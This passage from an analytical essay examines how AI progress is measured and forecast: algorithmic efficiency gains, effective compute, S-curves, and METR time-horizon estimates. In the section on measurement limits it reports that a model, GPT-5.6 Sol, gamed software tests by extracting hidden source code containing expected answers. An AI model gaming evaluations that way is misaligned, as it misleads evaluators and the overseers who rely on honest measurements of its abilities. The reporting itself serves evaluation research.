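The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. The figure of 3.7 for better allocation relies on the original Chinchilla constants, including the over-rounded exponent for data. The corrected constants give about 2.4. Using them would raise the transformer's share but would not change the 88% or the total, because the team calculated that share by dividing the combined gain by the gain from better allocation.

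The 22,000 figure is still 6.5 times the reconstructed total, and the true gap may be wider because Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues counted from 2014, whereas the reconstruction starts in 2012. If the compute needed halved every eight months for eleven years, the gain would be about 93,000-fold, or 28 times the reconstructed total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisation, many small innovations or errors in their exponents could explain the gap.

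Scale dependence also explains a large disagreement about how much compute the transformer saves. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a factor of only 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7, even at 10²⁵ FLOP. But in their formula, the transformer lowers the loss by the same proportion at every scale. If its advantage grew with compute, the formula would have attributed most of that growth to the passage of time. They also found that progress was much faster after the start of 2017, the year the transformer appeared, and that no other dividing year from 2016 to 2020 made such a difference.

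Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed a similar distinction between compute-independent advances, which help models of every size, and compute-dependent ones, which show their main benefit only with a lot of compute. In the team's experiments on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, described by Josephson (2025) in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, three compute-independent methods together gave about a 3.5-fold gain. One of them, FlashAttention, makes training faster without reducing the number of operations, so the saving in FLOP was probably smaller. The team estimated from earlier work that the transformer's gain was 10- to 50-fold at large scale.

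Josephson gives multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, as an example of an innovation whose value is easy to miss. It offered little in 2019, when researchers tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, but it later became important for large ones. Its gain in training compute was still only about 1x, meaning almost no saving, so an innovation can be very useful without contributing to this measure.

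The team classified the methods partly by judgement from the literature, because they did not test each one at several scales. Their results support the view that the transformer was exceptional, but provide little independent evidence about how quickly its advantage grows. Almost all the evidence about that growth comes from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

### How rising compute can look like better algorithms

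Suppose a laboratory adopts the transformer with older components, then keeps its methods fixed and only increases its training compute. Gundlach and colleagues fit this model's reducible loss as 74.9 × C^−0.089. The table uses this formula and the one for the LSTM to calculate how much compute an LSTM would need to match the transformer's loss, although only the first row is within the range of their experiments.

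| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM compute for the same loss | Gain over the LSTM | Gain over the same transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14 | 1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 62 | 1 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.8 × 10²² | 280 | 1 |
| 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 | 1 |

The laboratory has discovered nothing since the first row, but its measured gain over the LSTM has risen almost a hundredfold. The gain is proportional to C^0.33, because 0.089 divided by 0.067 is 1.33 and one power of C cancels. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the gain grows by 59% a year. An analyst who plotted the gain against time would see a steady exponential trend and could easily wrongly attribute it to a series of new discoveries.

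The rate of algorithmic progress depends on the reference model. For modern transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, Gundlach and colleagues find progress of about 63% a year as compute grows when the reference is an LSTM. Relative to modern transformers without the mixture-of-experts design, the gain is a constant factor of 2, so there is no progress after the initial step.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The comparison with LSTMs shows how much compute developers would need today if nobody had invented the transformer. Developers who already use transformers cannot gain that advantage again, so forecasts of their future gains from better methods should use their current methods as the baseline. Progress measured against an old baseline can look rapid for years even if developers' methods are not improving.

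The apparent progress also slows when compute growth slows. If spending on compute stopped rising and training compute grew only as fast as the price-performance of chips, 1.49-fold a year, the gain over the LSTM in this example would grow by 14% a year instead of 59%. A forecast that assumes slower compute growth but holds software progress at its past rate would therefore overstate progress, by an amount that depends on what share of future gains is scale-dependent.

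Small developers have also gained much less than the headline rates suggest. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the reconstructed gain is about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that ten years of Moore's law would have brought. Small developers may also overlook valuable innovations whose advantages appear only in larger runs.

### How far the experiments can support this

The largest LSTM runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation to 2023 covers five orders of magnitude, and small errors in the exponents greatly affect the result. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the LSTM's measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. A cruder test, which also changed the predicted losses at small scale, gave a range of 17 to 2.16 million. Scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the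 gain in both tests, so that finding is more robust than the estimate of the total.

The paper's revision history supports the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI, an earlier version extrapolated to a gain of over 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP, close to the figure the team was trying to explain. The total in the current version is about a sixth of the earlier one, partly because it stops at a lower level of compute.

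The LSTM's curve is also less certain than the transformer's. The transformer's exponent is close to the 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found, but the team found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs. Researchers took years to learn how to tune transformers at each size, and similar effort might have made LSTMs scale better. The team did adjust the learning rate for each design and tested a two-layer LSTM, which did worse than the single-layer one at every size. These checks make an obvious mistake less likely, but they don't show how the best possible LSTM would perform at 10²² FLOP.

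More importantly, the experiments left out improvements that do not appear in pretraining loss. They used one text collection and no post-training, so they could not measure the gains from better data or reinforcement learning. Some of the components they tested also make large runs more stable, which can matter more to a developer than a small reduction in compute.

Anson Ho, who led both of the earlier statistical studies, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess for all software progress, including post-training, was about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He stressed that this was a loose judgement, since nearly every published estimate relies on few data points and doubtful assumptions. Updated data had widened the 2024 study's 95% interval to between 1.5 and 64.

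He also doubted that better algorithms could account for progress this fast. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would make DeepSeek-V3 nearly a million times more efficient, even though the two models have fairly similar designs. He thought that better data and scale-dependent innovations both explained part of this gap, but that they might not explain all of it.

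One of his arguments counts against scale dependence as the main cause of recent progress. Models improved over the year before his review even though training compute grew little, and gains that depend on scale should have stalled. Improvements in data and post-training explain that period more plausibly. In the retraining experiment on datasets from 2019 to 2025, data also mattered more than design in small models.

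Ho's other example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model released in 2025. It used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From this, Ho estimates that software improved two- to fivefold a year. Comparing models with similar compute avoids the long extrapolation, but this comparison covers only one benchmark and cannot separate better algorithms from better data.

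### What remains after the transformer

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is more sceptical. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he argues that, apart from the transformer itself and the correction to how developers divide their compute, better learning algorithms have probably raised compute efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He relies heavily on the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues and adds a rough allowance for innovations they left out. Byrnes says he is far from an expert in training language models. His first estimate was a factor of 3 to 5, which he raised after readers pointed out what he had missed.

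He puts other improvements in separate categories. Better data and distillation make models more capable for a given amount of compute, but do not make the learning algorithm more efficient. Methods that let a model handle longer documents are important, but he found no good way to express them as a saving in compute. Engineering work can make a particular set of chips run much faster, but only up to their peak speed.

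Engineering gains are also easy to count twice. In Byrnes's example, a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, buys more chips, and finds that the larger cluster achieves only 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company might count this as a 1.5-fold improvement in software, but an outsider would see steady utilisation and more compute. Multiplying the 1.5 by the growth in compute would count the same gain twice. Byrnes suspects that this inflates an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that such gains had reached about fourfold a year. Amodei did not publish a breakdown, so Byrnes's suspicion is unconfirmed.

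As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while nanochat cost $73 seven years later. That is a fall of about 600-fold, or a halving every nine months. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

| Source of saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better training data | 8 |
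| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Engineering for the particular chips | 2.5 |
| Total | 600 |

He chose the factors to show that his account could fit the total, and did not measure them separately. The whole fall looks like the eight-month trend. But if the breakdown is roughly right, better learning algorithms alone improved compute efficiency only fivefold in seven years, or about 26% a year.

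Byrnes's 30% and Ho's tenfold rate can both be right, because Ho's figure includes data and post-training. Published evidence is weakest for those two parts. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use for post-training, and no public experiment has separated the effects of data and algorithms in models near frontier size.

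## What happens when the growth rates are multiplied

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. Genewein and colleagues assume that algorithms improve threefold a year, which is near the low end of the published estimates for software. If both rates hold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The largest model at the end of a year is then as good as one trained with the previous year's methods on 15 times the previous year's compute.

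### A steeper line that does not bend

After t years, compute has grown by a factor of 5^t and software by a factor of 3^t, so their product has grown by 5^t × 3^t = 15^t. The two growth rates in natural logarithms are 1.61 and 1.10 a year, and they add to 2.71 when the factors are multiplied. Compute doubles every 5.2 months and software every 7.6 months, while their product doubles every 3.1 months.

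On a logarithmic chart, the product of the two trends is a steeper line than either trend alone. The line is straight because effective compute grows by the same factor of 15 every year. It would curve upwards only if one of the two rates rose, as might happen if AI systems sped up AI research.

The table shows what happens if one trend slows. Halving a trend here means halving its logarithmic growth rate, so fivefold growth becomes 2.24-fold (the square root of five).

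| Scenario | Growth per year | Months per tenfold increase | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 15-fold | 10 | 760,000-fold |
| Software rate halves | 8.7-fold | 13 | 49,000-fold |
| Compute rate halves | 6.7-fold | 15 | 14,000-fold |
| Software stops | 5-fold | 17 | 3,100-fold |
| Compute stops | 3-fold | 25 | 240-fold |

Growth is exponential in every row, but the five-year totals differ by a factor of about 3,000. Errors in the estimated growth rates also compound. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in algorithmic efficiency at two- to sixfold a year. If compute also grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows 10- to 30-fold a year, and after five years the high estimate is 243 times the low one.

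Growth rates also add when inputs have different exponents, but each rate is first multiplied by its input's exponent. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, model research output as productivity × (computing capital)^0.2 × (researchers)^0.8. They took the exponent of 0.2 from the share of income that research organisations do not spend on pay. If computing capital doubles every two years, it adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 doublings of output a year, so on its own it doubles output every ten years. AI papers and patents doubled about that often over the long run, but an index of machine-learning benchmarks doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. Both terms in effective compute have an exponent of one because its definition already measures software in units of compute.

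### From effective compute to loss

When a developer divides compute optimally, the Chinchilla formula makes reducible loss proportional to C^−κ, where C is compute. Gundlach and colleagues give κ as 0.154 for the original study, and the corrected constants give 0.178. Multiplying effective compute by 15 therefore leaves 66% of the reducible loss with the original exponent and 62% with the corrected one. Without software progress, effective compute grows only fivefold, which leaves 78% and 75%, respectively.

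The next table starts from a compute-optimal model on Gopher's budget and uses the corrected constants, which put the floor at about 1.82.

| Year | Reducible loss, 15-fold growth | Total loss, 15-fold growth | Total loss, 5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.157 | 1.974 | 1.974 |
| 1 | 0.097 | 1.914 | 1.935 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 1.877 | 1.906 |
| 3 | 0.037 | 1.854 | 1.884 |

When effective compute grows exponentially, the loss curve flattens. The reducible loss falls by the same percentage every year, so the total loss falls by less each time, by 0.060 in the first year, 0.037 in the second and 0.023 in the third. To take another 0.060 off the total in the second year, a developer would need to increase effective compute more than 200-fold instead of 15-fold. There would then be less than 0.060 left to remove in the third year.

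This calculation assumes that a software gain moves a model along the same curve as extra compute does. It also extends the curve far beyond the training runs used to fit it, so the third decimal place means little.

### The scaling paradox

Toby Ord's essay *The Scaling Paradox*, written for the research group Forethought, contrasts the rapid progress of language models with the poor returns in their scaling laws. Ord defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Under Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, accuracy grows as the twentieth root of compute. Doubling accuracy therefore takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much compute.

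Computer scientists usually consider a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of its size, but in practice that power rarely exceeds three. Ord adds that software progress, as forecasters usually model it, doesn't change the exponent. A year of threefold progress divides every compute requirement by three, but halving the loss still takes a million times more compute.

The Chinchilla formula appears to predict much larger reductions in loss from added compute. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute (2^(1/0.154)), or about 49 times as much with the corrected exponent. At 15-fold growth a year, a 90-fold increase takes 20 months and a millionfold increase takes just over five years.

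Most of the gap arises because the two calculations halve different quantities. Kaplan's law has no floor, so Ord's figure applies to the total loss, while the 90-fold figure applies only to the part above the floor. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, lowering the total loss from 4 to 2 takes roughly a millionfold increase in compute, much as Kaplan's law predicts. Lowering it from 3 to 1.5 is impossible, because 1.5 is below the floor. The two laws therefore give broadly similar predictions over the middle of the range and diverge beyond it. Reducible loss is the better measure of progress, since no predictor could remove the rest, but even 90-fold is a large increase in compute for one halving.

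One reply is that small changes in loss can matter a great deal. In the table above, the first year's improvement of 0.060 is only 3% of the total loss. Over a passage of 100 tokens, though, it adds up to 6, which makes the correct passage about 400 times more probable (e⁶). Small gains also compound in tasks with many steps, an effect that *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) cites from earlier work. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.5%, that rises to 138 steps.

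In an older example from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%. By extrapolation, a billion dollars would raise the share to about 80% and a trillion dollars to 90%. But users had already beaten those figures by finding better ways to use existing models. CSET also warned that a fairly small improvement might "unlock" a valuable or dangerous capability.

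Ord accepts that scaling has worked. He says it worked because developers started with budgets small enough to multiply many times over, and because the financial return on a better model may grow much faster than its accuracy. The returns per unit of compute were always poor, so progress depended on buying far more compute each year.

### Trends with shared causes

In the table of scenarios, one trend can slow while the other continues, but that is unlikely if the same money pays for both. OpenAI has published charts in which its compute and revenue both triple each year, and it describes a cycle in which compute improves the models, better models bring in revenue, and revenue buys more compute. In Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord doubts that tripling compute directly causes revenue to triple. He thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute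 the company can afford. In that case, slower revenue growth would slow the purchase of chips for training and for the experiments that produce better software.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the second of these links. Let A be the software multiplier and E the compute that researchers use for experiments. They assume

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−b) × E^λ

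where λ measures how much extra experiments help and b how quickly new ideas become harder to find. (The paper calls the second constant β.) After a period of adjustment, the growth rate of software settles at λ/b times the growth rate of experimental compute. Fivefold compute and threefold software imply a ratio of 0.68. If the growth rate of all research compute halves, the growth rate of software halves too, and effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. If software were independent, the figure would be 6.7-fold.

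The difference is larger if investment levels off. A reply to Ord on LessWrong, *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, argues that software progress of 3x a year and hardware progress of 1.4x a year would still raise effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, software progress would eventually slow to about 1.26x a year in that case, and each tenfold increase would take about four years.

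The model probably overstates the link between compute and software progress, because it treats experimental compute as the only limit on research. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, software progress slows less as long as the number of researchers keeps growing. The model also excludes AI systems that do the research themselves.

A forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly links gains in algorithmic efficiency to growth in compute. It starts from annual growth of 4.5-fold in compute and threefold in efficiency, so each tenfold increase in compute has come with a 5.4-fold gain in efficiency. The forecast assumes that this ratio holds while compute grows only 10,000-fold over the next decade. Efficiency then rises roughly 1,000-fold and effective compute ten million-fold, or about fivefold a year. If efficiency kept growing threefold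 a year despite the slower growth in compute, effective compute would end up about 60 times larger.

Algorithmic gains that appear only at scale depend more directly on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues show that capability is not simply the product of algorithms A and training compute T. It offers an extreme alternative in which capability equals A × T until A reaches T, and then stays at T². With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing until compute grows. The paper also suggests that researchers may have developed methods that favour large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If that growth stalled, they might look for methods that work without it.

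These links also make the two factors harder to measure. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points out that laboratories choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work, for example in small experiments, so a statistical fit to past models cannot cleanly separate the effects of compute and better methods. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for such correlations might cut the estimated software gain from 2012 to 2023 by a factor of ten. Over eleven years, that correction would lower a threefold annual rate to about 2.4-fold, and the product from 15 to 12.

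### Gains counted twice and gains that expire

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists 2.5-fold annual growth in training data. Multiplying that in as a third factor would give 25- to 75-fold growth a year, which is 2.5 times too high because training compute already includes the extra data.

Savings from efficient designs are also easy to count twice. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, runs only part of its network for each token. An analyst can credit it with the compute that an equally good dense model would have needed, or count the operations it actually performs and treat the saving as software progress, but not both.

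A separate objection is that gains on different things do not multiply. One critic describes a farm where the apple harvest grows tenfold in the first year, the orange harvest in the second and the pear harvest in the third. If the three harvests were equal at the start, the farm now grows ten times as much fruit, not a thousand times as much. Similarly, a software gain from 2023 adds to progress in 2026 only if it still helps the models developers now build, on tasks that still matter.

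Some gains do not carry over to later models. Strict filtering of web text, for example, stops helping once compute is plentiful, and training material aimed at one benchmark loses its value when developers move on to another. Cheaper chips continue to help because they lower the cost of every model.

The largest software gains also seem to multiply with growth in compute, since the transformer and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute both became more valuable as models grew. But the share of software progress that clearly accumulates may be small. One comparison of transformer recipes, which leaves out mixture-of-experts designs, suggests that an updated version needs about a fifth of the compute of the 2017 original. That is a gain of about 31% a year over six years, close to Byrnes's estimate of 30% for learning algorithms. If only that much accumulates, effective compute grows about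 6.5-fold a year, and after five years it is about 65 times smaller than it would be with 15-fold annual growth.

Even gains on the same task overlap. The combined gain was only about 70% of the expected total on a logarithmic scale, both in the component tests by Gundlach and colleagues and in the experiment that retrained old models on new data. A forecaster should therefore use a measured rate for software as a whole rather than one built from a list of innovations.

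### How S-curves stack

Individual methods usually improve slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off, tracing an S-curve. Ge and colleagues prove a result about the product of several such curves. In their model, each curve grows exponentially until its midpoint and then flattens. If three curves have midpoints far apart, their product first grows as e^(3x), where x is time, then as e^(2x) after the first curve flattens, then as e^x after the second, and stops growing after the third. The product's exponential growth rate is roughly the number of curves still rising.

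A fixed set of S-curves therefore slows down in stages, although a few noisy measurements could make it look exponential. For growth to stay steady, a new curve has to start rising whenever an old one flattens. Suppose each new method eventually multiplies effective compute by 100 and one arrives every two years. Average growth is then tenfold a year. If methods arrive every three years instead, growth falls to 4.6-fold a year. If they still arrive every two years but each multiplies effective compute by only 25, it falls to fivefold.

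The new methods also have to multiply the gains from earlier ones. If each method only added to those gains, it would have to contribute about 100 times as much as the previous one to sustain the same trend.

Ge and colleagues think recent progress fits this pattern, with reasoning rising as pretraining flattened. They fitted a single S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. The fitted curve reached its midpoint, which is half its ceiling, in June 2025, so horizons could at most double after that if the fit were right. They have since grown by much more. The evaluation group METR estimated a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, in its January 2026 table, and 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

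That rules out the single curve, but not stacked curves. A second fit, with separate curves for pretraining and reasoning, put the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026, so it is too early to judge that fit. Ge and colleagues meant both fits to show that the same data could support a plateau, not to be firm forecasts. They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the assumption that the curves multiply.

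In his discussion with readers, Ord accepts that AI progress, like Moore's law, may be a long trend made of stacked S-curves, but he sees no guarantee that the next method will arrive on time. He expects scaling to contribute about half as much to progress as it has since 2020, with an appreciable slowdown from 2027. The LessWrong reply objects that someone could have made the same argument in 2023, as pretraining lost momentum, and that researchers have already found a new approach twice. Two successes are a reason to expect more, but they are little help in predicting how long the next one will take.

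### Repeated doublings of efficiency

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, calculates what would happen without growing budgets. Lu separates the computation that enters the scaling law from the energy needed to perform it. If the energy budget is the same every year and efficiency doubles d times a year, the total compute accumulated after t years is

C(t) = C₀ × [1 + (2^(d×t) − 1) / (d × ln 2)]

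where C₀ is the compute that one year's budget buys at the starting efficiency. The table applies this to ten years, using both Chinchilla exponents instead of the 0.063 in Lu's own illustration.

| Efficiency doublings per year | Total compute after ten years | Reducible loss left (exponent 0.154) | Reducible loss left (exponent 0.178) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11-fold | 69% | 65% |
| 0.5, as in Moore's law | 90-fold | 50% | 45% |
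| 0.75, as Hernandez and Brown measured | 350-fold | 41% | 35% |

Halving the reducible loss takes about ten years with the original exponent if the budget is flat and efficiency improves at the pace of Moore's law. At 15-fold growth a year, it takes 20 months.

Lu's conclusion that continued scaling requires repeated doublings is too strong for the near term, because larger budgets can also sustain scaling while they last. Lu acknowledges that bigger clusters contribute. The paper presents no new data, and the doubling rates it cites measure very different things. One measures the compute needed to match an old image classifier, and another measures the price of running a language model, which fell more than 280-fold in about two years. Only gains that lower the cost of training belong in the formula for training compute.

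If spending stopped rising and chips kept improving 1.49-fold a year, software would have to improve about tenfold a year, instead of threefold, to keep effective compute growing 15-fold a year.

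## From growing inputs to measured capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates for each model from many benchmarks, has risen roughly linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. Over the same period, the length of software tasks that leading models can complete has grown exponentially, doubling every few months. The two trends can describe the same progress because they are measured in different units.

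### How Epoch AI and METR build their scales

Both scales rely on item-response theory, a method examiners use to compare pupils who answered different questions. It gives each model an ability and each test item a difficulty, and assumes the chance of success depends on the gap between them. A statistical fit finds the abilities and difficulties that best match the results. Abilities have no natural unit, so an ECI point does not stand for any particular amount of work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes this as the drawback of combining many benchmarks into one index.

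METR ties ability to human working time instead. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025, and the current version has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from about a second to 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. For 29% of the tasks there is no reliable measured time, so METR uses an expert's estimate. The AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

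p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 imply a slope of roughly 0.6, which makes the 80% horizon a tenth of the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with this horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human comparison is with a new hire or contractor, and an employee who knows the project would often be faster.

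### One trend in three shapes

METR's curve is based on the assumption that a task becomes harder by the same amount each time the time a human needs to complete it doubles. A line of models that gains ability at a steady rate therefore doubles its time horizon at regular intervals. In the hypothetical case below, an index rises 14 points a year while the horizon doubles every four months. The last column applies METR's formula with a slope of 0.6.

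| Year | Index | Time horizon | Success rate on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 hour | 22% |
| 1 | 114 | 8 hours | 50% |
| 2 | 128 | 64 hours | 78% |
| 3 | 142 | 512 hours | 92% |

The index follows a straight line, the horizon an exponential and the success rate an S-curve. A reader shown only the success rate would think that progress had halved in the third year, and one shown only the horizon might expect explosive growth. The right scale depends on the question. If a model's value is proportional to the length of the jobs it can take over, that value grows exponentially here. If customers need a fixed type of eight-hour job done reliably, most of the gain comes by the end of the second year.

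Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption about difficulty by letting the relation between a task's difficulty and the time it takes humans follow any rising curve. The fitted curve was close to METR's straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

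Nguyen and Fithian also estimated ability directly, without converting it to time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to show ability on these tasks well, though the times in minutes are less reliable for models in the flat range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but see no reason for the straight-line relation to hold for tasks longer than those in the suite.

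### How fast the horizon doubles

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 214 minutes. The doubling time depends heavily on the starting year:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2019 onwards, larger set | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
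| 2023 onwards, larger set | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards, larger set | 89 days | 17-fold |

The estimates for shorter periods are based on fewer models, so one unusual result can change them a lot. The estimates in the last three rows also predate a correction that lowered the horizons of recent models. By November 2026, press accounts gave a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year. That is slower than the 89-day figure but much faster than the original trend.

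The March correction removed a term that had made every fitted curve too shallow. This cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons. In a note on the change, METR (2026) tried other reasonable ways to analyse the same data. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was the most sensitive to these choices because the model's ability was close to the limit of what the tasks could measure.

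| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Published estimate after the correction | 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
| Publicly available tasks left out | 7.2 hours |

The model's horizon falls in the second row, even though that row gives the model a better record than it had. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The third row depends on a handful of machine-learning tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of those tasks.

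The human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the longest times are probably overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of leading models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The choice of tasks has a larger effect, often changing the horizons by a factor of two in either direction. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the published interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so he could not tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

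### Where the measurement gives out

METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current task suite. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, so there are few failures from which to estimate an upper bound. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the 16-hour limit in May 2026.

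METR (2026) encountered a different problem when it tested the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June. The model often exploited faults in the test environment, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, as Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

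In September, METR (2026) turned to other tests, evaluating Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to rate. On 20 November 2026, it published a wider update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account by MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, while models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

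Another November study by METR used Anthropic's internal test scores, including those of three models better than any the public had seen. Trends in public releases can therefore lag behind what developers already have. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the internal scores began to rise about twice as fast around October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Public models alone give weaker evidence of a speedup. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they could be read as showing one jump at Mythos and no other change of pace.

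All these figures describe tasks that a person can specify in advance and, in most cases, a program can score. In *Against the METR graph*, the critic Nathan Witkin calls such tasks contrived, pointing out that they involve no other people or agents, few limits on resources and little penalty for mistakes. METR accepts much of this, and has found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. It also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons. So the growth rate probably applies more widely than any particular time horizon, but an employer can't use either to work out how many jobs a model can do.

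### Points per order of magnitude

A forecaster would like to convert growth in inputs into growth in capability. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* puts the growth of effective compute at about 15-fold a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. If the ECI rises 14 points over the same year, each order of magnitude comes with

14 / 1.2 ≈ 12 points

A horizon that doubles every four months grows by 0.9 orders of magnitude a year. Dividing that by effective compute's annual growth of 1.2 orders of magnitude gives 0.75, so a tenfold increase in effective compute comes with a horizon about 5.6 times as long.

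The conversion depends on uncertain inputs. If effective compute grew only tenfold a year, each order of magnitude would correspond to a gain of 14 points; at 30-fold growth, the gain would be about 9.5 points. The choice of models matters even more. Models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year, or 5 points per order of magnitude if their effective compute grew at the same pace. That compute may well have grown more slowly, since developers put most of their effort into reasoning.

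Even an exact ratio would not show that compute caused the gain, because any two quantities that grow steadily over the same years have a steady ratio between their growth rates. The cost of training runs rises 3.5-fold a year, so the same calculation gives about 26 points for each tenfold increase in cost, and it would give that figure even if the extra spending had contributed nothing. Part of the calculation is also circular. Researchers often measure software progress by how much better models perform than their training compute would predict. If they then use that measure to explain performance, some of the relation is true by construction.

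Benchmark gains in 2025 are also hard to explain by growth in chips and budgets alone. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% to 25% that year, and the best score on FrontierMath rose from about 10% to 25%. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, attribute these gains largely to better techniques rather than larger training runs. Effective compute can count such techniques as software progress, but then the growth of chips and budgets explains less of the gains.

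### Changing compute and little else

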